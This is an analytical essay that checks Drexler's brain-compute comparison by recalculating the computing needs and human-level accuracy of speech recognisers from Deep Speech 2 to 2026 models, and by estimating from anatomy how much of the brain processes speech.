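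A sentence a second is a strange choice for human speed, because at 15 words a sentence it comes to 900 words a minute, several times faster than people talk. At one sentence every five seconds, the machine would need only 20 GFLOP/s, and the estimate for the brain would fall to 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. His choice of speed therefore raises the estimate. His brain fraction may lower it, because "as much as" suggests that 1% is near the upper end of what he finds plausible. With a fraction of 0.1%, the original 100 GFLOP/s would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s.

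### Measurement and judgement

The estimates of how much computation the machine tasks need are the most reliable part of Drexler's comparison. They depend on the design of real programs, so anyone with the details can count the operations and correct him. The speed and price of the 2017 computer are also public. He warns that he has rounded everything "vigorously", but the rounding matters little compared with the other uncertainties.

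The size of each brain region could also be measured, but he uses rough figures, which he says a closer study of the literature could improve. He puts the visual cortex at about 20% of the brain in one passage and at more than 10% in another. He gives no source for his figures for the auditory and semantic cortex.

The last step is to estimate what fraction of the region the machine's task would need. He guesses 10% for speech and 1% for images, and for translation he guesses the share of the whole brain directly. Better brain scans alone wouldn't determine these numbers, because no part of the brain does exactly what the program does. He openly presents the fractions as his own judgement of what is plausible.

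The three tasks give estimates for the whole brain that are within a factor of ten of one another, although the computing power the machines need differs by a factor of 100. The estimates are this close because he gave translation a larger share of the brain. Had he used 10^-3 for translation, as he did for speech and images, the three results would have been 10^12, 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. The larger share may be right, since translation is a demanding task, but he chose all three fractions himself, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate measurements.

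The conclusion is more robust than the agreement between the estimates. If every brain fraction were ten times smaller, the highest estimates would rise to 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of the machine's capacity. If the machine tasks also required ten times more computation than assumed, the image and translation estimates would equal the machine's capacity, and the speech estimate would be a tenth of it.

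### Machines of 1 PFLOP/s

Drexler concludes that a 1 PFLOP/s machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw computing capacity, most likely by a factor of ten or more. He uses Moravec's retina comparison as a further check. It gives a machine-to-brain ratio of about 10, or over 100 after adjusting for the retina being more active than most brain tissue. He argues that anyone who rejects the conclusion must believe that a wide range of substantial tasks all need implausibly small fractions of the brain.

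The comparisons could all share a mistake, which would weaken this defence. All three programs might do a much shallower version of the job than the brain tissue he compares them with. Every fraction would then be too high for the same reason, and adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help.

Drexler knows that other methods, including Sandberg and Bostrom's, give much higher figures, although the simplest level of emulation he cites from their study, a model of neural populations, requires only 1 PFLOP/s. He also cites Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 and says it comes from matching neural events to digital operations. This is not quite fair to Kurzweil, who reached 10^16 by rounding up estimates made in much the same way as Drexler's. Kurzweil's actual estimate from hearing was 10^14. By that estimate, a 1 PFLOP/s machine would have ten times the brain's capacity, which is consistent with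 Drexler's results.

The comparison so far covers only running a finished program, but Drexler argues that training needn't be slow either. He estimates that training the speech and image networks takes about 10^19 FLOP, which a 1 PFLOP/s machine would complete in about three hours. Translation, at about 10^21 FLOP, would take it about twelve days. People need months or years to learn the same skills. Developers can also train a program on much larger machines and then copy it to as many computers as they like, so a program that requires a lot of computation to train can still require little to run.

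The speed comparison doesn't account for how much data each learner needs. A person can often learn from a single example, while the networks of the time needed enormous amounts of data and coped poorly with unfamiliar cases. He expected that software with broad human abilities would, almost by definition, have overcome these limits and would therefore train more efficiently. But he couldn't determine from his three programs how much computing that training would take.

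## How much computing does a machine need to recognise speech?

Drexler's speech estimate depends on his figure of 1 GFLOP/s for running Deep Speech 2. The Deep Speech 2 paper doesn't give a figure, but it describes the program's design in enough detail to calculate one. The result is about 8 GFLOP/s, so Drexler's figure is several times too low. Leading recognisers of 2025 and 2026 need more, roughly 15 to 100 GFLOP/s.

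### From sound to text

Digital sound is a list of air-pressure readings, typically 16,000 a second. A recogniser cuts this list into short overlapping windows and measures the energy at different frequencies in each one. The predecessor of Deep Speech 2, described in *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014), used 20-millisecond windows and started a new one every 10 milliseconds. Each second of speech became 100 frames, each with energies for 160 frequency bands. This stage needs only a few million FLOP/s.

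A neural network then processes the frames. At each step it gives a probability to every letter, to the space between words and to a "blank", which stands for no new letter. A spoken letter often lasts several steps, so the program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. For example, "cc–aa–t" becomes "cat", where each dash is a blank.

The network often spells words as they sound. Deep Speech's raw output included "bostin" for "Boston" and "arther n tickets" for "are there any tickets". A decoder corrects such errors by comparing many candidate transcripts, scoring each with the network's probabilities and a language model. The language model here is a table of how often short sequences of words occur in ordinary text. Many newer recognisers instead use a second neural network to write the text.

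### Counting the operations in Deep Speech 2

Nearly all the arithmetic in such a network consists of multiplying a number by a parameter and adding the result to a running total. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts each multiplication and addition together as 2 FLOP. If the network uses every parameter once per step, then

running cost = 2 × parameters × steps per second

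The best English version of Deep Speech 2, as Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Deep Speech 2*, has 100 million parameters in 11 layers. Three are convolutional layers, which look for small patterns in the frames. Seven are recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next, both forwards and backwards in time. The last layer produces the probabilities. The network takes one step for every three frames. If the frames are 10 milliseconds apart, as in Deep Speech, that makes 33 steps a second:

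2 × 10^8 × 33 = 6.7 × 10^9 FLOP/s

The formula underestimates the computation in the convolutional layers, because they apply the same parameters at many frequencies in every step. These layers have about 1% of the parameters, but with 160 frequency bands they add about 1.7 GFLOP/s, which brings the total to a little over 8 GFLOP/s.

The cost of training gives a separate check. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimate that each training pass over an example takes three times as much computation as running the network on it, since the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. So

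training cost = 3 × running cost × seconds of audio × number of passes

Baidu's engineers trained the network on 11,940 hours of speech, going through it 20 times, for a total of 860 million seconds. If running the network takes 8 GFLOP/s and training takes three times as much computing per second of speech, training would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Amodei and colleagues report "tens of exaFLOPs", and an exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOP. They also report that training took three to five days on machines running at about 50 TFLOP/s, which implies that running the network takes 5 to 8 GFLOP/s. They separately report three to six weeks on a single processor at 3 TFLOP/s, which implies only 2 to 4 GFLOP/s, perhaps because this figure covers smaller versions of the network.

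None of these checks gives a result as low as 1 GFLOP/s. Drexler's figure for training, about 10^19 FLOP, implies that running the model takes nearly 4 GFLOP/s. His 1 GFLOP/s might fit the original Deep Speech, since Amodei's group say their new models do nearly eight times as much computation per example, but this is only a guess.

Baidu also built a version for live use. The research version can't start until the speaker has finished, because some of its layers read the sound backwards. The live version, for Mandarin, has five recurrent layers that only run forwards and, judging by its design, about 88 million parameters. It runs one step every 40 milliseconds, which takes roughly 4.4 GFLOP/s. The live version got 6.1% of characters wrong, compared with 5.8% for the research version.

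These FLOP/s figures leave out the search through candidate transcripts, which consists mostly of memory lookups. The search uses a language model, which for English contains about 850 million word sequences and in one test cut the word error rate by about a third, from 14.9% to 9.5%. The Mandarin search needed over a million lookups for each 40 milliseconds of speech until the engineers found a way to skip most of them.

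### Was Deep Speech 2 as accurate as a person?

Drexler chose Deep Speech 2 because it can match or beat human accuracy. To compare the system with people, Baidu paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to transcribe the same recordings. Two workers transcribed each clip, typically about five seconds long, and could replay it as often as they liked. Baidu counted only the better transcript.

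| Test | Deep Speech 2, word error rate | Workers, word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear recordings (LibriSpeech test-clean) | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings (LibriSpeech test-other) | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand accents | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| Accents of Europeans who aren't native speakers | 17.6% | 12.8% |
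| Indian accents | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Newspaper text read in buses, cafés and streets | 21.8% | 11.8% |

The program also beat the workers on two sets of newspaper articles read aloud in quiet conditions. In Mandarin, it made slightly fewer errors than five people working together on 100 short voice queries. The claim of human-level accuracy therefore holds for clear, read speech and these short queries, but in real background noise the program made nearly twice as many errors as the workers.

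The human scores are not a firm standard either. After seeing the results, Baidu's engineers suspected that a general-purpose recogniser could improve little further on clean read speech. Seven years later, the best error rate on the clear audiobooks was 1.4% (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). A careful expert would presumably also have done better than the human score of 5.8%.

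The same researchers found that a machine could match a person on LibriSpeech and still make about twice as many errors as a person on other recordings. They suspect the difference comes from practice, since people usually take such a test without having heard recordings from the same collection, while most recognisers have trained on hundreds of hours of them. Only the human score then measures how well the listener copes with unfamiliar material.

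### Whisper

Radford and colleagues introduced OpenAI's Whisper recogniser to try to close this gap. They trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet and tested it without first training it on recordings from the test collections. The large version of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, a network trained on LibriSpeech, both got 2.7% of the words wrong on clear audiobooks. Across 13 other tests, Whisper averaged 12.8% of words wrong and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3%.

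"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" also compares Whisper with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings. The four services that relied on people alone did better than Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point, and the fifth, whose transcribers had help from a computer, by 1.15 points. This is better evidence of near-human accuracy than the audiobook results, though 25 recordings is a small sample.

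The computing Whisper needs is harder to work out because the program has two networks, an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the text. The large version has 1.55 billion parameters, about 630 million of them in the encoder. The encoder has 32 layers and represents each step as a list of 1,280 numbers. It takes 50 steps a second, so the calculations that use its parameters require 63 GFLOP/s.

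The encoder also uses attention, which compares each step with every other step in the same segment of sound. Whisper processes sound in 30-second segments of 1,500 steps each. In each layer, attention takes about 4 × 1,500 × 1,280 FLOP per step, which adds 12 GFLOP/s over the whole encoder. The decoder has more parameters than the encoder but produces only about four pieces of words per second of speech, so it adds only about 18 GFLOP/s. The total is about 93 GFLOP/s. Following five candidate transcripts at once instead of one would add about another 30 GFLOP/s.

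That total assumes the program can wait for each 30-second segment to finish. To update live captions every second, the program would have to run the encoder 30 times as often, which would take more than 2 TFLOP/s. With Drexler's brain fraction of 10^-3, the estimate for the whole brain would then be above 2 PFLOP/s, which would reverse his conclusion. But this would be an inefficient way to caption speech, and Baidu's live version shows that a recogniser can process speech as it arrives with little extra computing.

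A much smaller Whisper model, "tiny", has 39 million parameters and by the same method needs about 1.5 GFLOP/s. Its error rate on clear audiobooks is 6.7%, compared with 5.3% for Deep Speech 2. So by 2022, Drexler's figure was nearly right for a program only a little less accurate on that test than the one he had chosen.

### Recognisers of 2025 and 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks speech recognisers by their average word error rate on eight sets of English recordings, which include audiobooks, talks, meetings and company earnings calls. By 27 March 2026 the researchers had tested 86 systems. Cohere's Transcribe was the most accurate, with an average error rate of 5.42%. The rate for OpenAI's Whisper large v3, which has as many parameters as the earlier version, was 7.44%.

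Three of the other leading models give their size in their names:

- Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2, from Nvidia, scored 6.05%. It uses a design called FastConformer, which combines eight frames into each step and so takes only 12.5 steps a second. With 0.6 billion parameters, it needs about 15 GFLOP/s. At one byte per parameter it takes up 0.6 gigabytes, small enough for a phone.
- Canary-Qwen 2.5B, also from Nvidia, scored 5.63%. It passes the output of a FastConformer encoder to a general-purpose language model, which writes the transcript. Running all 2.5 billion parameters 12.5 times a second takes 63 GFLOP/s, and writing the text adds up to 20 more, so 70 GFLOP/s is a reasonable middle figure.
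- Granite Speech 4.0 1B, from IBM, scored 5.52%. The leaderboard doesn't give its step rate. A billion parameters would need 25 GFLOP/s at 12.5 steps a second and 100 GFLOP/s at Whisper's 50.

The leaderboard's speed tests are a rough check on these numbers. Srivastav and colleagues ran the models on an Nvidia A100, a chip that can do at most about 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Parakeet transcribed 3,390 seconds of audio per second on it, so it can't have used more than about 92 GFLOP/s for each stream of speech. This ceiling is about six times the estimate of 15 GFLOP/s, but chips rarely get close to their maximum speed.

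Live recognisers seem to need about as much computing as the larger of these models. One is Mistral AI's Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026) lists it with about 4 billion parameters and as "causal", meaning that it doesn't use sound from later in the recording. At 12.5 steps a second, it would need 100 GFLOP/s.

Speech recognisers still make more errors when the microphone is far away or people talk over one another. One collection of meeting recordings has each meeting twice, from headset microphones and from a single distant microphone that picks up everybody in the room. Radford and colleagues measured Whisper's error rate at 16.9% on the headset recordings and 36.4% on the distant ones. *NLE* (2026) describes a newer recogniser that lowers these rates to 8.3% and 21.4%, but its error rate is still more than twice as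 high on the distant recordings.

Longer recordings are also harder. On English recordings of more than 30 seconds, many of them interviews and earnings calls, the best system on the leaderboard, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, got 7.3% of the words wrong, while Cohere's Transcribe got 9.7% wrong. The leaderboard has no human scores, so it doesn't show whether any of these programs can transcribe difficult speech as well as people do.

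### How the choice of program changes the brain estimate

Every row of the next table uses Drexler's brain fraction of 10^-3, and only the program changes. In the accuracy column, "LibriSpeech" means the clear audiobooks and "leaderboard" means the average over the eight English tests.

| Recogniser | Cost of one stream | Word error rate | Implied brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2, Drexler's figure | 1 GFLOP/s | 5.3% (LibriSpeech) | 10^12 FLOP/s |
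| Whisper tiny | 1.5 GFLOP/s | 6.7% (LibriSpeech) | 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Deep Speech 2, recalculated | 8 GFLOP/s | 5.3% (LibriSpeech) | 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 15 GFLOP/s | 6.05% (leaderboard) | 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 70 GFLOP/s | 5.63% (leaderboard) | 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Granite Speech 4.0 1B | 25 to 100 GFLOP/s | 5.52% (leaderboard) | 2.5 × 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s |
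| Whisper large | 93 GFLOP/s | 2.7% (LibriSpeech), 7.44% (leaderboard, v3) | 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s |

All of these estimates are below 1 PFLOP/s, so Drexler's conclusion still holds after the correction, but by a much smaller margin. His machine has about 120 times the brain's capacity with Deep Speech 2 and only about ten times with Whisper large, instead of 1,000 times. With Whisper large, a brain fraction of 10^-4 would make the machine and the brain roughly equal.

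The estimate only shows how much computing is enough, so it should use the program that does the job well enough with the least computing, not Whisper large just because it needs the most. Whisper also uses part of its capacity for other tasks, since it transcribes 99 languages and translates into English. Radford and colleagues found that larger versions kept improving at translation and at other languages, while the gains in English got smaller.

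The amount of computing needed for a given level of accuracy has also fallen. Parakeet makes fewer errors than Whisper large v3 on the leaderboard with about a sixth of the arithmetic, and it runs 23 times as fast on the same chip. Some of this reduction could come from handling only English, but a later version of Parakeet, the same size, covers 25 languages and still has a lower error rate than Whisper, 6.32% against 7.44%. On the longer recordings the difference is smaller, 10.7% against 11.2%.

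About 15 GFLOP/s is enough to recognise English speech with accuracy like Whisper's, which implies 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain if the estimated fraction of the brain that recognises speech is right. Matching a human listener's ability to follow several people talking at once in a noisy room might take more computing, but nobody can calculate how much until a program can do it.

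## How much of the brain is used to understand speech?

Drexler assumed that the auditory and semantic cortex relevant to speech recognition makes up more than 1% of the brain, and that a program like Deep Speech 2 does the work of a tenth of that cortex. Nobody has measured the second fraction, but we can check the first against brain anatomy. The small area where sound first reaches the cortex makes up about 0.05% of the brain's volume. The superior temporal gyrus, the fold of cortex that contains most of the auditory areas, makes up about 1%. Adding the regions that deal with words and sentences raises the share to between 2% and 8%.

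### From the ear to the cortex

Hair cells in the cochlea turn the vibrations of speech into nerve signals, with different cells responding to different frequencies. Parker and Sweet (2018) describe the signals' route to the cortex in *Stereological Assessments of Neuronal Pathology in Auditory Cortex in Schizophrenia*. The signals pass through three clusters of cells in the brainstem (the cochlear nucleus, superior olive and inferior colliculus) and then the medial geniculate nucleus in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The superior olive compares the signals from the two ears, the inferior colliculus combines the results of the earlier stages, and the thalamus passes them on to the cortex.

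These stations are tiny. *Immunocytochemical profiles of inferior colliculus neurons in the rat* cites a count of about 400,000 neurons in the human inferior colliculus, taken from a single five-month-old baby. In rats, the inferior colliculus has several times as many neurons as all the lower auditory stations combined. If the same is true of people, the brainstem's auditory clusters hold no more than about one in 100,000 of the brain's neurons, so leaving them out barely changes the brain fraction.

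The timing of the brain's responses also suggests that most of the processing happens in the cortex. Itoh, Konoike and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebral cortical processing time is elongated in human brain evolution*, compared scalp recordings from 18 people, one chimpanzee, seven rhesus monkeys and four marmosets as they listened to sounds. The brainstem responds within about 7 milliseconds in people, apes and monkeys, and the first neurons in the primary auditory cortex fire after 10 to 20 milliseconds in both people and monkeys. A later response, which marks the start of a new sound, takes about 104 milliseconds in people but only 59 in the chimpanzee, 51 in rhesus monkeys and 43 in marmosets. The extra delay in people therefore arises in the cortex. Itoh's group suggest that the human cortex takes longer because it has more neurons, and that the longer processing time helps with sounds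 that change quickly, such as speech, but four species are too few to establish that explanation.

### The auditory cortex

The thalamus sends its signals to the primary auditory cortex, where neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring frequencies. This area lies on Heschl's gyrus, a ridge in the deep groove above the temporal lobe. *Descriptive anatomy of Heschl's gyri in 430 healthy volunteers, including 198 left-handers* places it in the inner two-thirds of the ridge, but people have one to three of these ridges in each hemisphere.

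The primary auditory cortex is hard to measure from an ordinary brain scan. Schleicher, Rademacher and colleagues (2001), in *Probabilistic Mapping and Volume Measurement of Human Primary Auditory Cortex*, found that its size and position vary a good deal from person to person, independently of the pattern of folds. Dick, Tierney and colleagues (2012), in *In Vivo Functional and Myeloarchitectonic Mapping of Human Primary Auditory Areas*, instead located it by its high content of myelin, the fatty insulation on nerve fibres. In scans of six adults, they found a strip about 1.9 centimetres long and 0.7 centimetres wide in each hemisphere, whose response to different frequencies matched the pattern seen in monkeys. They concluded that the area is much smaller than generally supposed.

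The surrounding cortex works on more complex features of sound. In monkeys, researchers call the primary areas the "core" and the two zones around it the "belt" and "parabelt", which handle successively later stages of processing. *Effects of Aging and Adult-Onset Hearing Loss on Cortical Auditory Regions* applies the same scheme to people but describes the extent and borders of the human auditory cortex as unclear. According to *An anatomical and functional topography of human auditory cortical areas*, the auditory cortex as a whole covers the upper two-thirds of the superior temporal gyrus. Parts of this gyrus respond strongly to the consonants and vowels that distinguish one word from another.

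The stages don't work strictly in sequence. Parker and Sweet describe fibres that run from the later auditory areas back to the primary one, so how a listener has interpreted a sentence so far may affect how the brain processes the next sound. This makes it difficult to separate hearing from language processing.

### Why Wernicke's area is a poor unit

Textbooks have traditionally attributed speech comprehension to Wernicke's area. In the 1870s the German neurologist Carl Wernicke noticed that people with damage to the rear of the left superior temporal gyrus had trouble understanding language. *From Broca and Wernicke to the Neuromodulation Era* describes the model that grew out of this observation and that Norman Geschwind revived in the twentieth century. In that model, the sounds of words travel from the primary auditory cortex to Wernicke's area, which extracts their meaning. If this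 model were right, you could estimate the fraction of the brain used to understand speech by measuring those two areas.

Neurologists disagree about where Wernicke's area is. Most authors have placed it in the superior temporal gyrus, as *How Extended Is Wernicke's Area?* explains, but some add the middle temporal gyrus below it or two neighbouring folds in the parietal lobe. *Standardization of presurgical language fMRI in Greek population* mentions definitions that reach as far as the inferior temporal gyrus. *Brain mapping for lower-grade glioma around Wernicke’s area* (2025) advises surgeons to identify the area by its function as well as its anatomy before they remove a tumour nearby.

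The brain fraction depends heavily on where the border of Wernicke's area is drawn. *CERMEP-IDB-MRXFDG*, a database of scans from 37 healthy adults, gives the central part of the left superior temporal gyrus 7.6 cubic centimetres of grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies of neurons. Adding the middle and inferior temporal gyri and the rear of the temporal lobe brings the total to about 45 cubic centimetres. One definition of Wernicke's area can therefore be six times as large as another, even without the parietal lobe.

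Studies of brain damage don't settle how much of the brain is used to understand speech. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense, and they have trouble understanding others. The injuries that cause it vary widely in location, and *Beyond Broca’s and Wernicke’s* suggests that this is why authors have drawn the borders of Wernicke's area so differently. Strokes and tumours also seldom stay within those borders. When an injury reaches several folds and the fibres beneath them, it may be impossible to tell which damaged part impaired comprehension.

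The Greek study notes that recent work on brain damage and brain imaging has cast doubt on the link between Wernicke's area and comprehension. But a 2026 review, *The Cortico-Cortical and Subcortical Circuits of the Human Brain Language Centers*, still calls the area necessary for understanding language. A proposal by Alfredo Ardila, Byron Bernal and Monica Rosselli, summarised in *Beyond Broca's and Wernicke's*, might reconcile the two views. They propose that a central zone in the superior and middle temporal gyri processes speech sounds and recognises words, while a surrounding zone connects words with their meanings. If they are right, injuries in different places could impair comprehension for different reasons.

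### Two routes through the brain

In the 2000s, Gregory Hickok and David Poeppel proposed a different account, in which the superior temporal gyri in both hemispheres analyse speech sounds and feed two pathways. The ventral stream runs through the middle and lower parts of the temporal lobes and connects sounds with meanings. The dorsal stream runs from the rear of the temporal lobe to the frontal lobe and connects sounds with the movements needed to produce them. Following a conversation relies mainly on the ventral stream, while repeating an unfamiliar word also requires the dorsal stream.

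Hickok and Poeppel placed the ventral stream in both hemispheres and the dorsal stream mostly in the left. They did so partly because people with damage to one hemisphere can often still recognise spoken words, whereas people with damage to both superior temporal gyri may lose this ability even though they still hear sounds. This suggests that each hemisphere can do at least some word recognition alone.

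Conduction aphasia is further evidence for two pathways. It can follow damage to the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres connecting the temporal and frontal lobes. People with the condition have trouble repeating words but can usually still understand them. According to the 2026 review, however, the same bundle also carries information used to process grammar, which is often essential to understanding a sentence. The dorsal stream may therefore contribute to comprehension too, so it can't simply be left out of the brain fraction.

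### The language network

Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and her colleagues identify each person's language areas by function. In a typical experiment, people lie in a scanner while they read or listen to sentences and then to strings of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences form the language network, a connected set of frontal and temporal areas, mostly in the left hemisphere. According to this account, the network processes the meaning and structure of language, whatever form it takes. Separate auditory areas process the sounds of speech.

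The language network's position varies from person to person, so *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022) combines scans from more than 800 people into a map of where the network is likely to be. Averaging scans without first locating the network in each person can blur it into neighbouring areas that do other jobs.

Other groups have found similar networks by different methods. *A SENtence Supramodal Areas AtlaS (SENSAAS)* compared brain activity for sentences and for word lists while 144 right-handed people listened to, read and produced them. It identified left-hemisphere areas involved in all three tasks. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* instead looked for areas whose activity rises and falls together. All five people in the last of its several groups had the network's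 main frontal and temporal regions, but some smaller regions appeared in only three or four. The core of the network therefore seems consistent, while its outer limits depend on the person and perhaps on the method.

How much of the right hemisphere to include is less clear. *Exploring the Relationship Between White Matter Tracts and Resting-State Functional Language Lateralization* (2025) examined 618 people and found that the language network was mainly in the left hemisphere in 78% of them and roughly balanced in the other 22%. The average score was 0.34. On the usual scale, where 1 means entirely left and 0 means evenly divided, this puts about two-thirds of the network in the left hemisphere and one-third in the right.

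That study may overstate the left hemisphere's share, since it measured how closely activity in other areas followed activity at a point in the left frontal lobe. SENSAAS can't correct for this, because it includes only areas that were more active on the left than on the right. The right hemisphere could help with comprehension even where it is less active than the left.

The two accounts conflict less than they might seem to, because they concern different abilities. Hickok and Poeppel's evidence for using both hemispheres comes largely from recognising sounds and single words, while Fedorenko's network responds to whole sentences. Transcribing speech requires recognising sounds and words, but also at least some sentence comprehension, because context is often needed to tell apart words that sound alike. Drexler describes machine transcription as partly auditory and partly linguistic, but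 "at a low semantic level".

### How big are these regions?

The narrowest definition of the speech regions includes only the primary auditory cortex. A strip of 1.9 by 0.7 centimetres has a volume of about 0.33 cubic centimetres if the cortex there is 2.5 millimetres thick, a typical value. The total for both hemispheres is about 0.67 cubic centimetres, or 0.05% of an average brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres.

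The middle definition is the superior temporal gyrus, including the auditory cortex on its upper surface. In the CERMEP scans, the central part of the gyrus has 7.62 cubic centimetres of grey matter on the right and 7.64 on the left, which together make up 1.1% of the brain. The whole gyrus's share is probably somewhat higher, because the measurement leaves out its ends.

The wide definition also includes the language network. The published descriptions used here give its location but not its volume, but the larger regions that contain most of it provide a rough bound. In the left hemisphere, the CERMEP scans give 10.8 cubic centimetres for the middle and inferior temporal gyri and 26.4 for the rear of the temporal lobe. *Regional Brain Volume Changes Across Adulthood* (2025) gives the three parts of the inferior frontal gyrus a combined volume of 21.2 cubic centimetres across both hemispheres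 in people in their twenties, so the left side has about 10.6. Together, these left-hemisphere regions total about 48 cubic centimetres.

The network can't fill all of this space, since the same regions also help with other tasks, such as recognising objects, but the total also leaves out parts of the network higher in the frontal lobe. The table assumes that the network's volume is between a third and all of the 48 cubic centimetres, though the third is a guess. The table doubles the network's volume for the version with both hemispheres.

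Nobody seems to have counted the neurons in most of these regions, so estimating their number requires another assumption, that each region has the average density of the cortex. If the grey matter of the cortex fills 500 to 600 cubic centimetres, its 16 billion neurons average about 30 million per cubic centimetre. The table uses this density in every row except the one based on Itoh and colleagues, and divides the results by 86 billion, the usual figure for neurons in the whole brain.

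| Speech regions included | Grey matter | Share of brain volume | Neurons (all inferred) | Share of brain neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: primary auditory cortex | 0.67 cm³ (inferred from measured area) | 0.05% | 20 million | 0.02% |
| Auditory cortex, scaled up from monkeys | 3.4 cm³ (inferred) | 0.25% | 103 million | 0.12% |
| Middle: superior temporal gyrus, central part | 15.3 cm³ (measured) | 1.1% | 460 million | 0.5% |
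| Wide: the same plus the left language network | 31 to 63 cm³ (partly measured, partly inferred) | 2.3% to 4.7% | 0.9 to 1.9 billion | 1.1% to 2.2% |
| Wide: the same plus the network in both hemispheres | 47 to 111 cm³ (partly measured, partly inferred) | 3.5% to 8.2% | 1.4 to 3.3 billion | 1.6% to 3.9% |

Itoh's group estimated that the human auditory cortex has 103 million neurons by scaling up from monkeys. In marmosets and rhesus monkeys, the auditory cortex has 0.7% of the neurons in the cortex. The group reduced this to a little over 0.6% for people, who have a proportionally larger prefrontal cortex. This estimate is five times the table's estimate for the primary auditory cortex. Either it covers more tissue than Dick's strip, or the proportion in monkeys doesn't hold for people, or the auditory cortex is more densely packed with neurons than average. Its share of the brain's neurons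 happens to be close to Kurzweil's 0.1%.

Measuring by neuron count instead of volume roughly halves each share, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. However, nearly all the neuron figures are derived from the volumes, so the two measures aren't independent checks.

The volumes above include only grey matter, but the brain's 1,350 cubic centimetres also include white matter, which is mostly connecting fibres. In the CERMEP scans, the central parts of the two superior temporal gyri contain 10.6 cubic centimetres of white matter. Including it raises their share of the brain from 1.1% to 1.9%. Some of those fibres probably only pass through on their way to other regions, so the grey-matter figure is the more cautious estimate.

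The measured volumes also depend on who is scanned and where the software draws the borders. The inferior frontal gyrus shrinks from 21.2 cubic centimetres in people in their twenties to 17.4 in their eighties. *Evaluation of volume measurements of neuroanatomical structures related to speech*, a study of multiple sclerosis, gives only 13.2. The disease may explain part of the gap, and different borders could easily explain the rest. For the superior temporal gyrus, the same study gives 13.5 cubic centimetres across both hemispheres, fairly close to the 15.3 from the CERMEP scans. The choice between a narrow and a wide definition matters much more, changing the share of brain volume by a factor of up to 160.

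### Comparing the measurements with Drexler's figures

Drexler's estimate that the relevant auditory and semantic cortex makes up more than 1% of the brain is well supported. By volume, the measure he used, the superior temporal gyrus alone makes up 1.1%, and it contains little of the cortex that deals with meaning. Including the left language network raises the share to at least 2.3%. By neuron count, the superior temporal gyrus makes up only 0.5%, but the share with the language network included is still above 1%.

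His estimate for the transcription task, 0.1% of the brain or 1.35 cubic centimetres, is twice the volume of the primary auditory cortex and about an eleventh of the grey matter in the central superior temporal gyrus. The estimate is plausible, but we can't confirm it from anatomy. A region's size gives only an upper limit on the tissue used for the task, and only if the region includes everything the task needs.

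If Drexler was right about the tenth, the middle and wide definitions give brain fractions from 0.05% (the superior temporal gyrus, by neurons) to 0.8% (the widest definition, by volume). With a recogniser that needs 15 GFLOP/s, the whole-brain estimate is then between about 2 × 10^12 and 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Drexler's own 0.1% gives 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, towards the upper end of this range.

The fraction of the brain used to understand speech would have to be much smaller to reverse his conclusion about the 1 PFLOP/s machine. If the primary auditory cortex, which has 0.02% of the brain's neurons, could transcribe speech by itself, the estimate for the whole brain would be about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The estimate would reach 1 PFLOP/s only if about 1.3 million neurons could do the task, roughly a fifteenth of the number estimated for the primary auditory cortex.

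## Do the program and the brain region do the same job?

A speech recogniser does part of the work of the brain's speech regions, plus a few things those regions don't do. Drexler accepts that "no actual neural system performs the same task as a machine", and he accounts for the whole mismatch in the brain fraction. He thinks image programs and the visual system overlap closely in the early stages, where both pick out simple features, and hardly at all in the later ones. He finds speech and translation programs even harder to compare with the brain, because they also handle some language.

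### What each of them does

| Job | Speech regions | Typical recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Turning speech into words | Yes | Yes |
| Using context to choose between similar words | Yes | To some extent |
| Following one voice among several | Yes | Poorly |
| Working out where a voice comes from | Yes, with the brainstem | No |
| Hearing who is speaking and in what tone | Yes, at least in part | No |
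| Following what the speaker means | Yes | Very little |
| Processing music and other sounds | Yes | No |
| Helping to produce speech | Yes | No |
| Learning new words and accents while listening | Yes | No |
| Spelling every word | Partly other regions | Yes |
| Keeping an exact record for hours | No | Yes |

Engineers often build a separate program for each of these jobs. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants*, for example, trained some networks to recognise words in noise and others to locate sounds, because that was easier than training one network for both. The figure of 15 GFLOP/s for a modern recogniser therefore covers only transcription.

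People are still better than the program at some jobs that both can do. For *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space*, Goldstein, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded four hospital patients around the clock as they talked to family, friends and staff. The study was about Whisper, but the recordings were noisy and often had several speakers, so the researchers paid people to help transcribe them.

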